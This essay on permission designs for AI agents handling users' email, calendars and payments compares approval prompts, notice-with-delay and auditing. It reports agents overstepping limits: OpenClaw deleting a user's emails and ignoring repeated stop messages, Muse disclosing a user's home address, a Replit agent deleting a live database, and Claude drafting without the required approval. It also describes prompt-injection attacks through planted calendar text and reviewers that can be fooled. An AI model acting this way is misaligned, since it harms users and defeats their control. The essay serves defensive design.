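# Approval prompts and after-the-fact auditing as permission designs for AI agents acting on users' accounts

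## How AI agents act on a user's accounts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions in outside software that do things like send an email or add a calendar event. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which needs its task spelled out. An agent can act directly on the world, for example on a flight-booking site, and can start from a vague request and fill in the rest. This makes agents useful for errands but also makes permission hard, because the user approves a request and the agent then chooses the details.

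An agent's developer has to decide how much control the user keeps over what the agent does. The agent can ask before each action, announce an action and go ahead unless the user objects, act immediately and leave a record for someone to check later, or follow rules that the user or the company wrote in advance.

Suppose a consultant gives an AI agent four tasks one morning: clear out old email, deal with a meeting invitation that came overnight, answer a client's question about a contract, and buy a ticket for Saturday's concert. By evening, the agent has deleted 200 old emails, accepted the invitation, sent the client a reply with an attachment, and bought an $80 ticket.

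### The sign-in grant

An AI agent needs access to a user's accounts before it can act on them. Users used to give outside programs this kind of access by sharing their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gained overly broad access with no time limit. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others.

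OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that represents a specific scope (what the holder may do) and lifetime. Usually, the program sends the user to a page run by the account provider, where the user signs in, reads what access the program is requesting and agrees. The provider then issues a token to the program, which attaches it to every request, and the service that holds the data checks the token before responding. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site without ever handling her password. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the program uses to obtain new access tokens as old ones expire, so a single approval can remain in force for months.

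Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services, an agent's software makes requests on behalf of the account's owner. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a desktop assistant that reaches a user's documents this way. One server establishes who is making the request and what access the user has granted. The file store then checks the access token, enforces its scopes (the permissions attached to it) and also applies its own policy.

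Scopes divide roughly into read access, which lets the agent view data, and write access, which lets it change data. Google publishes a finer list for Gmail. One scope covers viewing messages and settings, and another covers only sending. A "modify" scope covers reading, composing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The broadest scope adds that power, and Google tells developers to request it only if their application needs it. For the 200 old emails, the difference between these last two scopes matters most, because the broadest scope lets the agent delete the messages permanently at once, while "modify" lets it only move them to the trash, where the user can still recover them for a while.

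Agents' permissions also tend to grow. In security guidance for companies, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role because its first job only involves looking. Later the team wants the agent to fix what it finds, grants broader access than intended, and moves on. Microsoft advises keeping separate roles for reading and writing, and requiring an extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletion and export.

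### From a request to a tool call

A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside service, with details such as the recipient and text of a message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers these calls, describes the sequence. The agent's software asks each connected service for a list of its tools. Each tool comes with a name, usually a description, and a form specifying the details a call must contain. The model reads the user's request alongside the list, picks a tool and fills in the form. The software sends the completed form to the service, which carries out the action and returns a result. The software then passes the result to the model, which picks another tool or stops.

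The model might make four such calls to reply to the client: searching the mailbox for her name, opening the latest thread, fetching the contract from a file store, and sending the message. The consultant wrote one sentence, and the model supplied the address, the wording of the reply and the choice of file.

The model cannot send anything by itself. It produces text that names a tool and the details of the call, and the software around it either passes that text on or holds it back. Any design that intervenes before an action does so at this point. The protocol recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the form of the interaction to the developer. It also recommends showing the user a call's details before the software sends them, to prevent private data from leaking by accident or through an attack.

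Services can label their tools to help the agent's software decide when to ask the user for approval. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on these labels, a read-only tool from a trusted service may typically run without a prompt, while a destructive one triggers a confirmation dialog. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. The labels are only hints, since a dishonest service can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files. They also fit email rather badly. The "destructive" label separates changes that destroy something from changes that add something. Sending a message adds something, so a service can truthfully label a mail-sending tool non-destructive, even though a sent message is among the hardest things to take back.

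### Who the four actions affect

An action is reversible if the user can undo its effects, including those on other people. This is a stricter test than whether the app has an undo button, and the consultant's four errands vary widely in how well they meet it.

| Action | Who it affects | Can the user take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 200 old emails | Mainly the user | Yes, while the messages are in the trash; no, if the agent deleted them permanently |
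| Accept a meeting | The user, the organizer and the other guests | Mostly; the user can still decline, but others may have planned around the acceptance |
| Send a client a reply with an attachment | The client, the user, and anyone whose information is in the file | No, once the client has read it; the user can only send a correction |
| Buy an $80 ticket | The user and the seller | Only if the seller's terms allow a refund |

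All four are write actions, so the distinction between read and write does not help rank them. The number of items involved does not help either, because the deletion of 200 messages may be the easiest action to repair, while the user cannot recall the single reply.

### Why scopes do not settle the matter

An agent with permission to send mail can still send the wrong mail. The same token covers the right reply to the client, a reply with last year's contract attached, and a copy of the contract sent to a stranger. Scopes also combine powers that a user might want to keep separate. In Google's list, the scope for managing drafts also allows sending, as does the "modify" scope that an inbox-tidying agent would need. No scope on the list covers drafting alone, so a user who wants the agent only to write drafts has to rely on another control.

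Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell note in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that OAuth scopes are good enough for granting read access to a profile but too coarse for authorizing a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension lets a program include the amount, currency and payee in its request. The user then consents to that payment, and the servers enforce those terms. For the concert ticket, a grant to pay a named seller $80 would not cover a $300 seat.

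A form suits the reply less well. It could fix the recipient and perhaps the file, but the consultant can consent to the wording only by reading it, and the wording may concede a point the consultant never meant to concede. "Old" mail raises the same difficulty, because a three-year-old message may be clutter or the only copy of a warranty. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) illustrates the general problem with passport details. A company-wide rule that lets an agent send them only to recognized airlines would block a user who wants to book through a specialty travel service, and would be too permissive for someone who never wants to share them.

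### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

An agent with a valid token can do harm for several reasons that call for different checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates these reasons using incidents from the company's own use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The categories apply reasonably well to email and payments, but an incident log from programmers can't show how often each one occurs there.

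The simplest kind of error is a factual mistake. For instance, an agent might treat a shared resource as a test copy that nobody needs. The consultant's agent would make such a mistake if it attached last year's contract, thinking it was the current one.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, had told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her full inbox the agent started deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects" as part of the problem. Compaction shortens a long session's history to fit the model's working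 memory, and an early instruction can be lost as a result. Software that blocked every deletion until Yue pressed a button would have been a safeguard that did not depend on her instruction staying in the model's working memory.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The agent may understand the goal but do too much to reach it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent deleted copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on the local machine. The consultant's agent would overreach if it offered the client a discount to close the deal. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta's consumer agent Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer its user's home address without the user's knowledge.

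In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in an email, page or file that the agent takes for an instruction. According to the Model Context Protocol post, language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that someone else has put in the material they read. The post uses a test from the programmer Simon Willison, under which data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event. Their version relied on a tool that ran code on the user's computer. A plain mail-and-calendar assistant may lack such a tool, but an attacker could also use a tool for sending email to get the data out.

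The consultant's agent meets all three conditions. If the overnight meeting invitation contained an instruction to forward the client's contract to another address, the agent would already have every permission needed to do so, and each permission looked reasonable when the user granted it. The danger of an email search tool therefore depends on what else the agent can reach in the same session. Microsoft gives the same warning about agents that combine email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository.

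An injected instruction usually produces overreach as well, since the user never asked for the contract to go anywhere else. The distinction still matters for choosing a check, because a mistaken attachment may look wrong to anyone who glances at the file name, while an attacker can word a planted instruction so that the resulting action looks routine. Designers do not always say which problem they are addressing. Of 21 proposed systems for user-set permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed, ten assume a well-meaning agent that can err or fall for planted text, and six define no threat. Anthropic lists one further cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote that it was not seeing this in practice.

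### When each design steps in

The designs differ mainly in when somebody judges the action. The earliest judgment is a standing rule, set before the task, to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action. Such rules often consist of an allow-list of actions that always run and a deny-list of actions that never run. The consultant might let the agent move any newsletter older than two years to the trash and forbid purchases above $100.

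The next point for a permission check is after the model chooses a tool and before it makes the call. Under per-action approval, the action waits until the user allows or denies it. Under pre-action notice, the agent tells the user what it is about to do and proceeds unless the user stops it. If the consultant is on a plane and can't respond, the reply to the client stays unsent under per-action approval but goes out under pre-action notice. An automated reviewer can also work at this point, using a second model to judge each proposed action so that no person has to.

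The last stage is the after-the-fact audit, in which a person or program reviews what the agent has done. Chan and colleagues place channels for reporting incidents and mechanisms for rolling back actions at this stage, and treat the means of intervening in an action as a separate layer. The review depends on the audit log, the software's record of what the agent did, when, with what details and on whose authority. Microsoft warns that a log may show which tool ran but not who authorized the action or whether it was within the intended scope. A log that holds only the model's written replies is useless for an investigation.

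Commercial products mix these designs. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, read-only tools are on an allow-list and run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Most other actions go to an automated reviewer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that this arrangement would become the default for new sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026. The arrangement suits coding better than email, which has no equivalent of version control for sent messages. Among consumer agents, Muse has a separate system that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse,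 its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and gave the chatbots among them access to a test Gmail account. Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each permission: always allow, blocked, and needs approval. When creating a draft was set to "needs approval", Claude sometimes created one without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that its permission settings covered, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without asking. These products change quickly, so this behavior may not last.

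## The case for asking before each consequential action

Most supporters of per-action approval want a prompt only for actions with consequences, such as sending a message, spending money, sharing a file or permanently deleting something. They don't want one for every tool call, since an agent may make dozens of calls that only search or read.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues for keeping people in these decisions. Its central claim is that an agent's software has no other reliable way to learn what the user wants. The paper surveys 59 academic papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026, including coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

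### Only the user knows what the user meant

The consultant asked the agent to answer a client's question about a contract, but didn't specify which version of the contract to attach or whether to concede the client's point. An automated check that compares the agent's reply with the request therefore can't settle either matter.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways this kind of check goes wrong. A request can authorize too much, as when "read the file and follow its instructions" covers whatever an attacker has written in the file. It can also give too little detail. If a programmer writes only "fix this bug", a checker has no basis for judging borderline changes.

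Wang and colleagues accept the common reply that better models will make fewer such errors, but they argue that part of the problem is unrelated to capability because only the user knows the missing facts. They cite an experiment on software tasks in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that could not. This result supports open questions more strongly than approval dialogs. A question like "Which contract did you mean?" lets the user supply new information, while a dialog with two buttons only lets them accept or reject what the agent has chosen. An approval dialog for email should therefore also let the user edit the message.

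However, Wang and colleagues also cite a system called AutoPermissions that predicted users' approval decisions from context with 85.1% accuracy. It got about one decision in seven wrong, an error rate that may be tolerable for archiving newsletters but not for replying to clients about contracts.

### What a pause is worth

A pause is worth most when the user can't repair the action afterwards. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the user stops when asked), *L* the loss that would remain after any attempt at repair, and *k* the cost of the interruption, including the delay. Asking is worthwhile when

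*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose an agent drafts a consultant's replies to clients, one reply in 100 is wrong, and a wrong reply costs the consultant $2,000. If the consultant catches half of the wrong replies when prompted, each prompt saves $10 on average, which easily justifies half a minute of reading. If the agent instead moves an email to the trash by mistake and restoring it takes a dollar's worth of effort, a prompt with the same error and catch rates saves half a cent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them explains why supporters want prompts for sending and paying but not for tidying. The value of each prompt also depends heavily on the catch rate, which falls if frequent prompts wear down the user's attention.

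A pause also lets the user stop a wrong action without knowing what caused it. The agent might attach last year's contract by mistake, offer the client an unrequested discount, or forward the contract to a stranger because of text planted in a meeting invitation. A hold on outgoing mail lets the consultant refuse any of these, while a filter for planted text would check only for the last.

In principle, an automated reviewer, such as a second model, can also judge any action. Wang and colleagues object that text that can fool the agent may also fool a model guarding it. A person checking the recipient line is much less vulnerable to that attack, though they can still overlook a strange address.

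Wang and colleagues also found that 15 of the 21 systems used per-action approval, which they call runtime approval, and that none used what they call intent anchoring, in which software automatically checks each action against the user's original request. They treat this as a natural experiment that favors human judgment, but the evidence is weaker than that. A company can add approval dialogs for many reasons, including to shift responsibility to the user, and a count of products doesn't show how many bad actions their users stop. The survey also relied on public documentation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check that OpenAI released for its coding agent Codex that same April, so the absence of such checks did not last. The argument from missing information doesn't depend on these counts,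 and it applies to email at least as well as to code.

### A sound approval, step by step

A good approval procedure must guarantee that the user sees the real action and that the software carries out only that action. For the client reply, this means showing the user the reply that will be sent and sending only that reply.

When the model calls the mail-sending tool, the software recognizes the call as consequential and holds it, so nothing goes out if the user never answers. The hold works only if it covers every route to the same result, which is difficult with agents that operate a web browser. A call to a mail tool has labeled fields for the recipient and text, but a call to click a spot on a screen has neither, even if the spot is the "Send" button. In Michael and Roesner's tests, ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail through its remote browser without asking, which shows how permission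 settings for one route can fail to cover another.

Next, the software shows the user in plain words what will happen. For an email, it shows the full address as well as the contact's name, the complete text, and each attachment with its date and a way to open it. For a purchase, it shows the seller, the items and the full cost. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends including shipping, taxes and recurring charges in the cost, since a cheap trial can turn into a monthly bill.

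If the user agrees, the software ties the consent to those exact details. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a harmless message and use it to send a different one. One way to do this is to store the approval with a hash of the call, a short code that changes if any character of the call changes. The approval should work once and expire soon. Tom's Guide suggests a similar rule for email, in which the user approves the exact wording and recipients of each message, and that approval never covers the next one.

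Payment companies have built this kind of limit into the payment itself. Crowdfund Insider's *Stripe Enables Instant Checkout In ChatGPT And Launches Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2025) describes Stripe payment tokens that work only for a specific merchant and cart total. OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that used these tokens, in March 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026) reports that the shopping process was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them a 4% fee.

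The effect of a call can change while the software waits for the user's answer, even if the call itself stays the same. A colleague may have edited the shared contract file, the client may have written again to withdraw the question, or the seller may have raised the price. Before acting, the software should compare the file version, the latest message in the thread and the total with what the user saw, and ask again if any of them differs.

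The software then executes the stored call. It should not tell the model to "go ahead and send it", because the model might reword the message. It also needs to check whether the action succeeded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's caution that approving a payment does not necessarily mean the retailer has accepted the order. If the result is unclear, an automatic retry could buy the ticket twice.

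Finally, the software records in the audit log the details the user saw, the user's answer, the time and the result. It should log refusals too. If an agent proposes the same payment three times in different forms, the log should make that pattern easy to find.

### Keeping the agent's model out of the request

The simplest way to build an approval prompt is to tell the agent to ask before it acts. The agent then writes something like "I've drafted the reply to your client. Shall I send it?" and waits for an answer in the chat. With this design, the model decides whether to ask, how to describe the action and how to interpret the answer, and it can get each of these wrong.

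Summer Yue's agent deleted her email despite an instruction to confirm before acting. An agent that does ask may leave out the detail that matters, either because it doesn't know that the attachment is out of date or because it is following a planted instruction to keep the description short. It may also read too much into the reply. If the consultant writes "Looks good, but check the dates", one model might send the message at once and another might revise it first.

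Wang and colleagues make a related complaint about the written instruction files that many coding agents use in place of enforceable rules. Because the agent interprets the file with the same model that an attacker may have compromised, they call relying on the file "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave."

It is safer for ordinary code to read the recipient, text, file and price directly from the paused tool call and display them to the user. The user's answer then goes to the software holding the call, not into the conversation. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan strengthens this separation because the model can't produce one by generating text, as it could with the word "approved".

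This arrangement ensures that the user sees the real action, but it can't ensure that the user understands it. The model still writes the body of an email, and the user may miss a concession in the third paragraph. A summary might help a busy reader, but if a model writes it, the user again depends on a model's description. A few words can faithfully show recipients and prices, but they can't easily convey the meaning of a long message.

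### Muse, Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

Several consumer products now use parts of this design for email and purchases. Meta runs its agent Muse on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated cloud computer that also holds the user's data. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. None of Muse's actions can reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. According to Meta, Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users can also choose whether Muse can send mail or only read it.

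Because of this separation, an attacker who takes control of Muse through planted text still has to get any action past Sentinel, a program that Muse does not run. But Sentinel also decides which actions the user sees, so it protects the user only as well as it judges what is sensitive. In the keyboard sale mentioned earlier, Muse gave a buyer its user's home address without the user's knowledge, so no approval request had shown him the address, and the disclosure could not be undone.

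OpenAI's Dots, launched on September 29, 2026, are personal agents that keep working between conversations. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that every dot comes with default rules about which actions need the user's consent. Users can add Custom Rules that determine which actions a dot can take independently, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. When an action could affect accounts or share information, an automated check also compares it with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Only the user can do some tasks, such as changing a password.

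OpenAI sets a stricter limit on work that nobody has requested. A dot can look through connected apps for useful things to do, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that the dot's tools for this research can only read information and save private notes. Custom Rules can't lift this restriction. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Approval works well here because the agent does all the preparation and the user spends a few seconds on the step that affects someone else.

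ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began rolling out to dots on November 13, 2026, follows the approval procedure more closely. The user saves a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card, then approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The payment network then creates a substitute number with its own expiration date and security code, and any purchase made with it goes on the user's real card, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real number. The approval also creates a record of the purchase, which could help with disputes, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

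The Wallet therefore places its check at the credential, which suits an agent that shops through a browser. The software doesn't have to work out which click is the purchase, because the agent has no card number to enter until the user approves. But while an expiration date limits how long a substitute number is useful, it does not by itself stop a merchant from charging more than the approved total, which Stripe's tokens were meant to prevent. Tom's Guide points out that Dots can also make approved purchases with cards that users have saved on merchants' websites. Those purchases don't go through the Wallet, so Tom's Guide advises users to set one spending rule for all payment methods.

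### When an agent asks too often

OpenAI soon ran into the main practical objection to this design, which is that the assistant asks for permission too often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), Alexander Embiricos, who leads the company's product team for businesses, said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2026 that OpenAI had been criticized for Dots' very conservative initial settings, which made it constantly ask for permission. He said that OpenAI would adjust the settings and also needed to build "super granular" controls.

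TechCrunch found that Dots would not accept read-only access to cloud storage. If a user can't limit an agent to reading files, only the agent's rules and approval prompts can keep it from changing them. Finer permissions at sign-in would make some of those prompts unnecessary.

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, but still checked before important actions. Users still approve every Wallet purchase. The post gives no figures for how often dots asked before or after the change, so it's hard to tell how much it reduced the burden on users.

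Dropping repeated approval requests is often harmless. If the consultant approves a reply and the mail server fails, the agent should not need a second approval to send the identical message. It is harder to tell whether an old permission covers a new action. A consultant who said "yes, send her the contract" on Monday may not want the agent to send her the revised contract on Thursday. If a model is used to judge whether Monday's permission covers Thursday's message, the system is again guessing what the user intended, which approval was supposed to make unnecessary.

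### Ways to ask less, and what they give up

Wang and colleagues agree that current approval systems overburden people. They write that a single request to a coding agent, such as reorganizing a program's login module, can set off dozens of prompts. An email assistant with four errands would produce fewer, but one that runs all day across several accounts could easily produce as many. Designers can reduce the number in several ways.

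Muse and Dots both ask the user only about sensitive actions. This removes most prompts with little downside if the software sorts actions correctly, but an action wrongly classed as routine goes ahead without the user being asked. Sorting by tool is crude, since the same mail tool sends both thank-you notes and contracts. Sorting by the circumstances of each call is more precise but requires judgment. Wang and colleagues cite a research system called RTBAS, which asks for confirmation according to risk. In controlled experiments, it prevented all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. Those experiments tested deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often such a system would catch an honest mistake, such as attaching the wrong contract.

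**Asking once per session** lets the user click "always allow" or give the agent free use of a tool until the task ends. The user approves a kind of action without seeing any of the details, and often before the agent has read the email or web page that might mislead it. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks steadily widen what an agent may do, and that only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow it again. They connect this to an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. They trace the loss to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during development work. The equivalent for email would be a permission to send freely that the user granted for one batch of party invitations and then forgot.

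An agent can ask for approval once per plan by listing its intended steps. The user can then correct a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work, while already thinking about the task. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that software look for ambiguities in a request and ask about them at the start. The drawback is that a plan describes actions whose details don't exist yet. For example, "Reply to the client and attach the contract" doesn't include the wording of the reply. Agents also change their plans as they learn more. A plan can fix the recipient and a maximum price, and the software can ask again if an action departs from them, but the user still has to read the final text to approve it.

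Coding agents often act freely inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to other files and the network, and ask only when they need to leave it. Wang and colleagues note that this reduces flexibility, since useful work often lies outside the sandbox. For email, the closest equivalent is a drafts folder, where an agent can write and rewrite without affecting anyone. The user needs to approve only the sending. Calendar invitations and purchases have no natural equivalent, although a shopping cart comes close.

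### The consultant's four errands

With a sound approval procedure, the consultant's morning would produce at most four prompts.

| Action | What the user sees | What the software checks before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 200 old emails | One prompt for the whole batch, with senders, dates and a searchable list, and whether deletion is permanent | The batch contains the same 200 messages |
| Accept a meeting | Organizer, guests, time, and any conflict with other events | The time and guest list have not changed |
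| Reply to the client | Full address, complete text, and the attachment with its date | The text and file are identical, and the client has not written again |
| Buy an $80 ticket | Seller, event, date, seat, total with fees, refund terms, and card | The seat and total are the same |

The agent could skip the first prompt if it only moved messages to the trash. Whether it should ask about the meeting is harder to decide, since the user can usually decline later with little trouble. The reply and the ticket clearly need a prompt.

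If the overnight invitation contained planted instructions for the agent to forward the contract, a fifth prompt would show an unfamiliar address and a file the consultant had not asked to send. The consultant could refuse without knowing anything about prompt injection. The wrong contract in the client reply would be harder to spot, because the recipient and subject would look right and only the date on the attachment would reveal the mistake.

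Each prompt also makes the errand depend on the consultant being available. If the consultant is on a six-hour flight, the client waits for an answer that may already have been correct, and the concert may sell out.

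## The case for giving notice and a chance to stop

Giving notice before acting lets an agent finish tasks while the user is busy. For example, an agent could tell a consultant at 10:05 that it will send a reply to a client at 10:15, then send it unless the consultant objects. With an approval prompt, the reply would stay unsent until the consultant answered.

A notice design has four parts. The delay is the time between the announcement and the action. The default on silence is what the agent does if the delay runs out without an answer. The channel is how the announcement reaches the user, such as a phone alert or a line in a chat window. The stop control is whatever the user presses or types to cancel. All four have to work together, since a ten-minute delay is useless if the alert goes to a laptop in a closed bag.

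A product can let an agent proceed without the user's reply for some actions but require it for others. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an online catalog of agents, OpenAI's agent could ask the user for feedback and in some cases continue if none came. It still needed the user's input for certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart.

### When silence should count as consent

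The choice between notice and approval matters most when the user is away. Suppose the user won't see any message for six hours. Under notice, every wrong action goes ahead. Under approval, the action waits, and the user then stops a share *c* of the wrong ones. If *p* is again the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss it causes, approval saves *p* × *c* × *L* on average. Its price is *W*, the cost of making the action wait. Notice is the better choice when

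*W* > *p* × *c* × *L*.

With the invented figures used earlier for a client reply (one in 100 wrong, half of those caught, a $2,000 loss), the right-hand side is $10, so the software should hold the reply if a six-hour wait would cost the consultant less than $10. For the $80 ticket, the same error and catch rates give 40 cents, even if a wrong purchase wastes the full price. A real risk of the concert selling out probably costs more than 40 cents, so notice makes sense, as long as a spending limit rules out a $300 seat.

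Notice therefore works best where delays cause serious problems and mistakes do little harm. The calculation covers only ordinary mistakes, however. If an email is going to an address the consultant has never used, a planted instruction may have prompted it, and one in 100 greatly underestimates the risk.

### A delayed send

The simplest form of notice is a delayed send. Some email programs hold every message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. This helps a person who notices a missing attachment just after pressing "Send". When an agent sends the message, the user may not be looking at a screen, so the delay has to be much longer.

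If the consultant checks for alerts every 30 minutes and the agent sends each reply ten minutes after giving notice, a notice that arrives at a random moment has a one-in-three chance of being read in time. If the consultant would recognize half of the wrong replies, the design stops only one in six of them. A 30-minute delay would stop half of them, but every correct reply would also go out half an hour late.

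The software can reuse most parts of a sound approval process, including the stored message and the last check for changes. The software, not the model, should run the timer and handle the cancel button, because the model could lose track of either. The timer should start when the alert reaches the consultant's phone, so that the software doesn't count the consultant as silent when the phone has no signal.

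### A plan first, and checkpoints later

An agent can also give notice of a whole task by showing its plan and starting a minute later unless the user changes something. Many details emerge only after the work starts, as they do with a plan that needs approval, so the user may still have to check the work along the way.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when users should check an agent's work. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, including travel booking and document processing. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take over its screen at any time, but six people said this left them unsure when to look.

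When something had gone wrong, participants usually compared the result with what they wanted, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. More frequent checks add interruptions but shorten the search for the error and leave less work to redo.

Zhou and colleagues turned this into a scheduling problem. If each step succeeds with probability *a*, the chance that the first error falls on the *m*th step after the last check is *a*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *a*). For each possible error, the model multiplies this probability by the time needed to find the error and redo the work from that point. It sums the results and adds the time for the check and for the rest of the task. It works backward from the final step, where the user always checks, to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

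In one five-step example, the second step succeeds 70% of the time and the last three succeed 85% to 90%. A user who has verified step 1 should check again after step 2, after step 3, and then only at the end, so that the checks cluster where errors are likely.

The researchers then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Thirty-nine preferred checkpoints during the task, seven a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from about 265 seconds to 229. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with an early error, which went about 29% faster. Tasks with an error in the middle went about 2% faster, and those with a late error went 4.5% slower.

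These results support showing a plan and checking early, but they provide little evidence about treating silence as consent, because the checkpoints waited for an answer. The experiment planted an error in six of each participant's seven trials. At the assumed accuracy of 87.5% per shopping step, an agent has only about a one-in-three chance of completing eight steps correctly. Under the same model, a more accurate agent needs fewer checks.

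The model also measures only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. That assumption holds when the agent fills a shopping cart incorrectly, but not when it sends a concession to a client. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems add mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Watching the agent work

A user can also watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a "Watch Mode" that required the user to actively oversee certain critical tasks, such as sending email. The screen showed a running account of the agent's actions, and the user could pause or stop the agent or take over the browser. OpenAI trained the agent to ask permission before making a purchase. The phone app alerted users when a task was done, too late to stop it. OpenAI now marks the post as outdated.

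Coding provides better evidence on how people use the power to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

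Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, they interrupt about 9% of turns. Some increase is also to be expected, because users who approve each action can reject a bad one without interrupting the agent. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented or how many the users missed.

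Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that much of this oversight is ordinary collaboration. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone.

The lessons for email are limited, because a programmer can often repair a bad edit after interrupting the agent. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, almost half were for software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer, so an email assistant would presumably have a much higher share. Sending takes less than a second, so even an attentive user needs a delay beforehand to be able to stop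 it.

How closely people watch an agent also varies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that how carefully practitioners examined an agent's work depended partly on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. A consultant who delegates email because the morning is busy is unlikely to watch the agent write it.

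### The stop messages that failed

Summer Yue asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting her email anyway, and although she was watching, she couldn't stop it from her phone.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, with notes about clearing everything old. Yue explained that compaction had dropped her original instruction.

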